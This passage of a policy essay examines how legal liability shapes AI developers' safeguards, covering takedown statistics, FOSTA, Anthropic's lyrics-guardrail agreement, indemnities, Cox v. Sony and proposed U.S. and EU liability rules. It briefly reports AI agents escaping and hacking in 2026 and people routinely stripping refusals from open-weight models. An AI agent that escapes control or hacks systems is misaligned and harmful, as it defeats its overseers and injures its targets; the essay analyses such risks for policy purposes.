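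Nearly 30% of the requests were of questionable validity. In 4% of requests, the targeted material did not match the work the sender said it was protecting, which implies about 4.5 million such mistakes in the full set. Another 15% raised doubts about whether the sender had properly identified the work or the copy. About 7% raised fair use questions.

Serious questions were even more common in a separate sample of requests to Google's image search, where 70% raised them. But one person had sent 53% of the sample, and all of those requests were probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the share falls to roughly 36%.

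A questionable request is not necessarily wrong, and these figures do not show which requests Google honored. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"* reported that Google acted on 97.5% of the requests it received. If that rate applied to the web search sample, Google would have honored at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

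Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the sample was mostly notices to Google and so cannot describe takedown requests in general. The objection is fair, and it limits how widely the 30% figure applies. Google also helped pay for the research, although Urban and colleagues say neither of their funders directed it or saw the results before publication. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) notes that many studies of over-removal come from people with a particular interest in free expression, and that more data from copyright owners and other victims could show how often companies fail to remove what they should.

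Urban and colleagues also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen online services and notice senders. Most services still received few notices and had people review them. A second group received so many automated notices that it automated its replies. A third group went beyond what the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material themselves. Services in the second group tended to move into the third as they received more notices, so some of the filtering was a response to the cost of handling them. Smaller services feared that courts or industry custom would turn these measures into a standard they could not afford.

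The volume has since grown greatly. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed five billion takedown requests in 2025, and that a single company working for book publishers reported more than 3.2 billion links.

### Closing a service instead of policing it

Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 with a law known as FOSTA. The law exposed websites to more civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking, and made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

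Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States within days of the Senate vote, before the president had signed the bill. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. Reddit banned several forums the same week. The timing and Craigslist's explanation make the Craigslist closure the clearest case in which liability caused a company to act. The closure was also clearly over-removal, because people had used the ads for ordinary dating.

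The effect on trafficking is much less clear. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that federal prosecutors had brought only one case under the new criminal provision, and that the market had moved to sites abroad, which made it harder for the police to gather tips and evidence. But the FBI had seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, five days before FOSTA became law, and that seizure alone could have dispersed the market. Prosecutors had built the Backpage case on older statutes.

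Craigslist could afford to drop its personal ads because they brought in little or no money. An AI developer might similarly withdraw a companion chatbot or a free image tool if the law made it risky to offer. It is much less likely to withdraw a general-purpose model that earns most of its revenue.

### Anthropic's agreement on song lyrics

The music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and asked the court a month later to order effective guardrails against copied lyrics. When they renewed the request in August 2024, they asked Anthropic to "maintain its already-implemented guardrails".

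Anthropic and the publishers settled that part of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which the judge signed on January 2, 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep the guardrails on its current models and apply them consistently to new ones. It may change the guardrails as long as it does not "materially diminish" their efficacy. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting past the guardrails, Anthropic must investigate and explain in writing how it will fix the problem, or say that it will not. The publishers can then go back to the judge. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing.

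Anthropic could breach the court order if it let the filter get worse, so the filter's quality is legally important even though it no longer affects contributory liability.

It is harder to say whether the lawsuit caused Anthropic to build the guardrails. The change in the publishers' request suggests that Anthropic added or improved them after being sued. But in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Reaches Agreement With Music Publishers Over AI Copyright Dispute*, Anthropic said that it already had "numerous processes" to prevent infringement and that the agreement was consistent with its priorities. The publishers also sued for direct infringement, so the case can't show what secondary liability alone would have achieved.

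Despite the agreement, the publishers used the guardrails against Anthropic in their amended complaint later that year. The agreement also left the dispute over training unresolved. Loeb & Loeb reports that the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics, partly because the requested order could have covered hundreds of thousands of songs and given Anthropic no clear way to comply.

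### Contracts that pay customers to keep filters on

In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot products against copyright suits over what the products generated, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. The promise covered only customers who had used the built-in guardrails and content filters. OpenAI's terms for business customers have similarly excluded customers who disable or ignore its filtering features.

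This condition can make a filter worth more to a customer than it would be under the law alone. Suppose losing a copyright suit would cost the customer $5 million, and the filter reduces the yearly chance of losing one from 2% to 1%.

| Contract | Expected cost with the filter off | Expected cost with the filter on | What the filter saves the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
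| Indemnity whatever the customer does | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Indemnity only if the filter is on | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

An indemnity that covers customers only if they use the developer's filter strengthens their reason to use it, whereas an unconditional indemnity removes that reason. The developer also has a reason to improve the filter, because it pays when the filter fails.

Other contracts make the user bear the risk, as MiniMax says its terms do. Such a term does little to protect the developer from losses caused by an individual user who cannot pay, but if courts enforced it against large business customers, the developer would have less reason to prevent infringement. A contract may also split the risk, with the developer covering some claims up to a limit and the customer covering those that arise from its own prompts or data.

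The indemnities began as copyright suits against AI companies were multiplying, and Microsoft said it was responding to customers' concerns about such claims. So liability contributed, partly through customers' fear of being sued themselves. The indemnities mainly cover intellectual property and would not help the firm that lost $80,000 to a fraudster's emails.

### Blocking characters, or paying for them

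When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in September 2025, people could make videos of well-known characters unless the copyright owner had opted out. Within days, as copyright owners complained, Sam Altman promised them more control under a system closer to opt-in. In December, Disney announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and a three-year license for some of its characters. Brooklyn Law School describes the license as covering both Sora and image generation in ChatGPT.

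A license can give a developer a reason to build better filters, because the developer has to separate licensed characters from unlicensed ones. But it also reduces the need to block the licensed characters. Brooklyn Law School points out that smaller copyright owners may lack the bargaining power to get a similar deal.

The threat of a copyright suit is not enough to predict what a developer will do. Midjourney kept generating Disney's characters after Disney sued it. OpenAI had more to gain from a partnership with Disney than Midjourney did, and it is a much larger company with other products to protect.

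### Has anyone relaxed since Cox?

*Cox* is the closest thing to a natural experiment, because it suddenly removed a legal threat that internet providers had faced for years. At oral argument, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked why Cox would keep sending warnings to subscribers if it won. Cox's lawyer answered that Cox was a good corporate citizen, but conceded that the company would face no liability risk if it stopped.

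The threat largely disappeared. Within a month, the major record labels dropped their suits against Verizon and Altice for good, according to TorrentFreak's *Record Labels Drop Piracy Lawsuits Against Altice and Verizon*. They had sought more than $2.6 billion from Verizon, alleging that it had received over 100 notices about each of more than 500 subscribers. Van der Sar reports in *RCN Urges Judge to Toss the Major Labels' 'Last' Piracy Liability Lawsuit* that RCN, a smaller provider, has told a court it faces the last suit of this kind from the major labels.

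No internet provider or AI company appears to have announced looser enforcement since the decision. That is weak evidence that enforcement hasn't changed, because a company can send fewer warnings or leave a filter out of date without telling anyone. Cox may have been stricter while it faced the $1 billion verdict. TorrentFreak's *ISP Cox Hands Six Month Internet Ban to Alleged Repeat Infringer* describes a customer's suspension after the verdict, but a single case can't show how Cox treated its customers in general.

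Lawyers disagree about whether internet providers will do less to stop infringement after *Cox v. Sony*. An article in the National Law Review says providers now have no incentive to police their networks. Suzanne Hengl, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026), does not expect a "material shift" in enforcement, partly because the Court focused so much on Cox's own efforts. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, argues that the Court did not tell providers to ignore infringement, but Bercu works for USTelecom, a trade group for providers.

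The advice companies get from their lawyers may be a better guide. Hayes and Dunn, in *Knew It But Didn't Stop It*, recommend that providers keep a system for handling notices and "detailed logs of enforcement actions" to show that they discourage infringement. Since *Cox*, such logs are mainly useful to the defense. A company following this advice would keep sending and recording warnings whether or not they worked.

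Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian hosting company, was ignoring copyright notices long before the *Cox* decision. It once advertised "DMCA Ignored" services, referring to the statute that created the copyright safe harbor. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the company cited *Cox* to try to escape a $42 million judgment and lost. On its website, it still welcomes sellers of internet television and calls Ukraine "much more tolerant to copyright breaches". A company willing to advertise this way was probably never going to be a careful gatekeeper, and a foreign host may doubt that anyone will collect an American judgment.

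### Would companies have built the safeguards anyway?

Companies also have reasons other than liability to adopt safeguards. Jeffrey Wakolbinger, another lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, calls enforcement "good business" because large platforms do not want to be known as pirate sites. Business customers can refuse to buy a model that might embarrass them, and insurers can demand safeguards before they cover a developer. Employees can also press for action. The plaintiffs say OpenAI's safety staff wanted to call the Canadian police. OpenAI later promised to refer more threats to the police, after a mass shooting that brought both public anger and the prospect of lawsuits, so it is hard to attribute the promise to either one alone.

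Some safeguards do not depend on court judgments. Three leading developers strengthened their protections against biological weapons because of their own test results, and no victim of such a weapon had sued them. Liability may still have influenced them, because a developer can fear a lawsuit that nobody has filed, particularly one large enough to bankrupt it.

Knowledge of infringement still matters to liability under trademark law, so comparing how a marketplace handles trademark and copyright complaints could help separate the effect of liability from that of other pressures. Concern for its reputation and pressure from customers and staff should lead the marketplace to act on complaints about both counterfeit watches and pirated films. If it became slower to act on copyright complaints after *Cox* but not on trademark complaints, liability would be the most likely reason. Researchers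 would need the company's complaint records from before and after the decision, and they would have to account for the vicarious copyright claims that *Cox* left in place.

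## Which legal changes would reward safeguards?

Under several current rules, a developer can reduce its legal risk by testing less, keeping fewer records or giving up control of its model. Most proposals to change this focus on negligence and product liability, because those claims don't require proof that the developer knew about or intended a particular wrong. Other proposals would keep some safety research out of court or protect developers that pass an audit.

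### Could the developer have done better?

In 2007 the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued that the Supreme Court should have decided *Sony* with a test from product liability law. A court would ask whether the company had a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible one that would have prevented enough harm to outweigh any loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would have won anyway, because the alternatives for its recorder would have hurt lawful users and done little for copyright owners.

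A version adapted to AI would cover a developer's processes as well as its model. A court would consider whether the developer had asked people to try to make the model misbehave (red-teaming), filtered prompts and outputs, cut off repeat infringers, and let outside researchers study the model.

For the developer whose users commit 1,000 infringements a year, monitoring that costs $2 million and prevents $20 million in harm would be a reasonable alternative. A developer that didn't monitor could be liable regardless of what it knew. The stricter filter in the over-blocking example would not be a reasonable alternative, because it prevented $5 million in harm but blocked lawful use worth $8 million. The test also gives the developer a reason to act on the infringements it finds, because a court would consider how it treated repeat infringers.

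Developers might stop inventing safeguards if a court could later fault them for every one they didn't use. This is more plausible in copyright than in physical safety, since some customers prefer a product that copies. But rivals, universities and security companies also build safeguards, so a developer could not keep them off the market by refusing to invent them. A bigger problem is that courts would have to work out which safeguards were feasible in a particular month, mostly from companies' confidential records.

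Courts would require better safeguards as technology improved. A small company would have to keep up, although the court would weigh the cost. Open-weight developers would lose some of their present protection, because a court could examine how they filtered training data and whether they made refusals hard to remove. The court would also have to decide whether hosting a model is a reasonable alternative to publishing it. If it is, few companies would risk publishing a capable model; otherwise, they could still avoid paying for monitoring by publishing. A related idea is to reduce vicarious liability for developers that adopt reasonable safeguards, so that keeping control of their models would expose them to less liability.

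After *Cox*, only Congress or the Supreme Court itself could adopt this test for contributory copyright liability.

### Liability whether or not the developer knew

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would apply a similar test to many other harms. People could sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product, and defects. A plaintiff who challenged a design would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a missing warning, the plaintiff would have to prove only that the developer should have foreseen the risk. If the product was defective and unreasonably dangerous, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care".

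The bill's definition of design includes testing, auditing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data, so the bill gives developers a strong reason to test models and train them to refuse. It gives them less reason to monitor users, because a court would judge the design as it stood at the time of "sale or distribution". A plaintiff could argue that a company distributes a hosted model again with every update, but the bill doesn't settle that. A developer that ignored a flagged user would mainly risk liability under ordinary negligence law.

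The bill covers financial injury, so it could apply to fraud. But its list of who may sue includes individuals and government lawyers, not companies, so the small firm that lost $80,000 might not be able to sue under it.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The alternative-design test partly answers this objection, since a plaintiff could not win a design claim by proposing a safeguard that ruined the product. The bill does not state such a limit for its defective-product claim. Bexis (2025), writing on a blog for product liability lawyers, objects that the bill's findings appear to draw on chatbot suits in which no court had yet held a company liable.

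The bill would also apply to harm from before it became law, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a summary from the sponsors. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks this raises questions of fairness and due process. Covering past harm also does nothing for safety, because a developer cannot go back and add a safeguard that would have prevented it.

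The bill would not exempt small companies or open-weight developers. A developer would escape the defective-product claim if someone else's modification was the sole cause of the harm and the developer had neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. People remove the refusals from open-weight models so routinely that a developer could hardly claim not to have anticipated it. Compliance with safety regulations would count in the developer's favor but would not decide the case, so an outdated regulation would not set the standard. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as still in committee.

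The escapes of AI agents in 2026 led to narrower bills. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced one that would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to a Taiwanese news report, a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). This would fill the gap in current hacking law, which requires someone to have known about the intrusion. A developer that tested its agents for hacking skills would create proof that it knew. But skipping the tests would help it little, because it could still be liable for what it should have known, and reasonable safeguards would protect it whether or not it tested.

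At a hearing on September 30, most of Hawley's fellow Republicans stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The most detailed list of safeguards is in the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. Courts deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider usage monitoring, filters that resist circumvention, independent red-teaming, and how quickly the developer investigated reports of harm. Developers would also have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years. If the records were missing,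 the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. That would remove much of the advantage that Arlen and Kraakman found in keeping no records.

The model bill applies to anyone who develops a sufficiently dangerous model, so it could cover a small company. It would also hold open-weight developers responsible for modifications they should have known the release would enable.

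### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it didn't look for the defect.

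A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety while the product remains under its control. The provider of a hosted model therefore has a reason to watch for problems after release and fix them. A developer also cannot safely rely on hiding its test results. If a victim presents a plausible case and the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

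The directive compensates people, not companies, and only for injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. It wouldn't help the defrauded firm, a songwriter or someone a chatbot had libeled. It also leaves national courts to decide when a criminal's misuse shows that a model was defective.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A university that gives away a model's weights would probably qualify, but a company that builds a commercial product on them would be liable for the product. Small companies have no general exemption. Products must be as safe as people are entitled to expect, and that standard can rise as safeguards improve.

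### Paying for harm despite reasonable care

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers pay for some harms even when their models had no defect. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which carry strict liability, meaning that people must pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggests that courts could treat building and deploying unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as "abnormally dangerous" and apply the same rule. Legislatures could also impose strict liability for specified harms. At the September hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

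The legal category traditionally covers uncommon activities, and using a chatbot is common. Weil's argument works better for training the most capable models, which few companies do. Applying the category to that training would still greatly extend existing law.

Even strict liability cannot make a developer pay in full for a disaster whose damages exceed its wealth, or for one that leaves nobody to sue. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when smaller accidents reveal the same danger. Suppose deploying a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $100 million. It also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a $20 million accident with the same cause. To make the developer bear the expected loss from the catastrophe, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages if the accident occurred.

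American courts could not easily award that much. They usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards above nine times the actual damages will be constitutional, and this one would be 500 times. Weil has also proposed compulsory insurance, which would help when the developer could not pay.

The proposal could also encourage the wrong safeguards. A developer might spend $5 million on a patch that prevents the $20 million accident but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. Weil concedes that liability could lead companies to eliminate such "warning shots" without doing much about the larger risk. The proposed remedy is for courts to award large punitive damages only when the most cost-effective ways to prevent the accident would also have reduced the chance of catastrophe. That is the right condition, but judges would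 have to estimate how much measures that prevent smaller accidents also reduce the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured.

Strict liability rewards any refusal training, filter or response to misuse that costs less than the damages it avoids. It leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer, so it does not lock in particular safeguards. But for ordinary misuse, it can discourage monitoring that helps victims trace harm to the company. This matters less for a catastrophe, which investigators would examine closely even if the developer kept poor logs.

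The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability only for frontier developers and only for very large harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Startups, universities and deployers would be exempt. Publishing a model's weights would no longer end the developer's liability, which would continue for five years for foreseeable catastrophes involving the model or its derivatives. Because the developer could not monitor those uses, it would have to decide before release whether the risk was acceptable.

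### Safe harbors for developers that pass an audit

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, backs a different approach. Companies could choose to have an independent organization certify that they met a higher standard of care, and certified companies would get some protection from liability (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025).

An early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers of certified models a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to BillTrack50. A court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness in a negligence case, so the presumption would mainly have made the certificate harder to rebut.

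That could still be valuable. Suppose a developer that monitors well has a 20% chance that a jury will find it careless and hold it liable for the $30 million in frauds it failed to stop. Its expected cost is $6 million. If certification reduced the chance to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million, so the developer would pay up to $4.5 million for the audit and any safeguards it required. A company with a tenth as many users would save only $450,000, which might not cover the audit.

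These bills have advanced, though often without a strong legal reward:

- **California:** The legislature passed a revised SB 813 on August 30, 2026 and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. A Fathom co-founder had told Axios that the revision would change the type of legal protection on offer.
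- **Virginia:** The governor signed a law in April 2026, but it only orders a study of independent verification, as Fathom (2026) reports.
- **Connecticut:** The legislature passed a voluntary pilot program, according to Fathom.
- **Ohio:** A draft bill includes a rebuttable presumption for developers that complete verification, according to Citizen Portal.

If certification brings no protection in court, developers will seek it mainly to reassure customers.

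Verifiers might compete by being lenient, since the companies they assess are also their customers. The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill by Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, tries to prevent this by licensing verifiers and letting the government revoke the licenses of those that do poor work. Fathom praises the bill for setting a general standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", instead of writing one testing method into law.

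An audit standard can become outdated quickly. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 813 with minimum standards based on existing law and advanced standards based on emerging best practices. Linking liability protection to the advanced standards would encourage developers to keep improving, while developers who only had to meet the minimum for protection would have a reason to stop there. The certificate should expire when the developer substantially changes the model.

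Certification is most useful for encouraging monitoring and filters, which an auditor can inspect in advance. It gives a developer less reason to act on a particular warning, unless the standard covers how developers respond to warnings. A plaintiff who proved that a certified developer had ignored a flagged attacker should be able to overcome the presumption. For open-weight models, the auditor could certify only the original release, not the thousands of altered versions.

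Illinois legislators considered a much broader shield in SB 3444, under which a frontier developer would not be liable for certain catastrophic harms if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and if it met other conditions (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and that Anthropic opposed it, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The law firm Steptoe's August list of enacted laws (2026) includes another Illinois safety measure, SB 315, but not SB 3444.

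The recklessness test in SB 3444 could discourage testing. A developer would be easier to call reckless if its own tests had shown that a model could help build a weapon than if it had never checked. Mandatory tests would reduce this problem, but the bill's liability shield would still remove most of the financial reason to do more than the law required.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. According to PYMNTS, developers would have to publish their model specifications. This requirement would encourage disclosure but give developers little reason to monitor or filter.

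### Protecting the act of looking

Discovery generally covers any relevant information that isn't privileged, so a defrauded firm's lawyers could obtain a red-team report showing that the model wrote convincing bank emails and use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger, or at least could foresee it. The rule against hearsay would rarely keep the report out, because it is the company's own statement.

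Involving lawyers gives limited protection against disclosure. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential requests for legal advice, but not the facts behind them. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had arranged the work. The court thought the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

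Rule 407, the evidence rule that could restrict the studios' use of Midjourney's video block, applies only to safety measures adopted after an injury. It does not protect tests done before release, and it may not protect an investigation done after an injury. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule did not exclude a manufacturer's analysis of a fire in a logging machine.

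An example shows what a privilege for internal testing could change. Suppose a model has a flaw that will cause $40 million in harm. A $1 million test would find the flaw, and a free fix would then halve the harm. The developer has a 20% chance of being held liable if it never tests, but a 60% chance if it tests and the plaintiff can use the report.

| Developer's choice | Expected cost without a privilege | Expected cost with a privilege |
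|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $8m | $8m |
| Test and fix | $13m | $5m |
| Test but do not fix | $25m | $9m |

The probabilities are guesses. If they are right, the privilege makes testing worthwhile for the developer but cuts the reward for fixing the flaw from $12 million to $4 million, because the plaintiff can no longer show that the developer knew about it. A privilege that ended if the developer failed to respond reasonably would protect testing without weakening the incentive to fix flaws.

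American courts have mostly resisted a general privilege for self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews on a ship. It said companies already have good reasons to conduct them, including avoiding lawsuits. AI developers have those reasons too, but the argument is weaker for a test that is expensive, optional and likely to uncover something alarming.

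Congress has created narrower protections. Since 2005, hospitals have been able to send safety analyses to specialized organizations without exposing them to most plaintiffs, while patients' original medical records remain available. A law for AI could similarly protect the analysis a developer gives to a public safety body but leave the underlying logs open to victims. This would fit the Future of Life Institute's rule on preserving records. A complete privilege would conflict with that rule and could hide a victim's only proof.

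Outside testers need a different kind of protection. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly. MiniMax's counterclaim against the studios shows why a researcher might want that promise in writing. A company's promise isn't enough for tests that may be crimes, such as checking whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorized testers run that check.

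Legal protections for outside testers don't require any particular safeguard, so they cannot lock developers into an outdated one. Small companies could benefit most from outside testers because they can afford fewer of their own. Anyone can already test an open-weight model without an account, but its developer cannot fix copies that people have downloaded.

### Keeping the intent test and regulating directly

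Legislators could leave the secondary liability rules unchanged and require developers to use safeguards. A regulator can require monitoring even if no victim could ever trace a fraud to the model, and can fine a developer that finds danger and ignores it. The duty applies before anyone gets hurt, and a developer does not avoid it by staying ignorant of the danger.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for developers to design products with the aim of preventing "catastrophic risks" (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). They also wanted to let the government block some releases, with a role for the federal courts. The White House preferred voluntary commitments. Roll Call reports that AI executives signed a document that month describing controls and audits, and that President Trump called the document "morally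 binding". A company that broke such a promise might face a deceptive-practices suit, but the promise alone creates no new legal duty to monitor.

Regulation can have gaps too. California's frontier AI law, for example, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Liability can apply to dangers that legislators did not anticipate, and it gives developers a reason to use safeguards that no rule covers. Supporters of regulation can reply that incident reports would let an agency update its rules, whereas a court may take years to decide one case.

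A rule requiring a particular filter could soon be obsolete, so a general duty with regular updates would work better. Size thresholds could spare small companies the cost of compliance. Open-weight developers could comply with testing requirements, but not with an order to monitor every user. For open-weight models, regulators would have to impose the important conditions before release or, in effect, prohibit publishing the weights.

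Regulation can leave liability in place. The federal framework that Trahan and Obernolte drafted in June 2026 would preserve product liability and other common-law claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws. If the final wording also displaced state negligence claims, a federal duty limited to catastrophes could leave developers with less reason to stop ordinary fraud than they have now.
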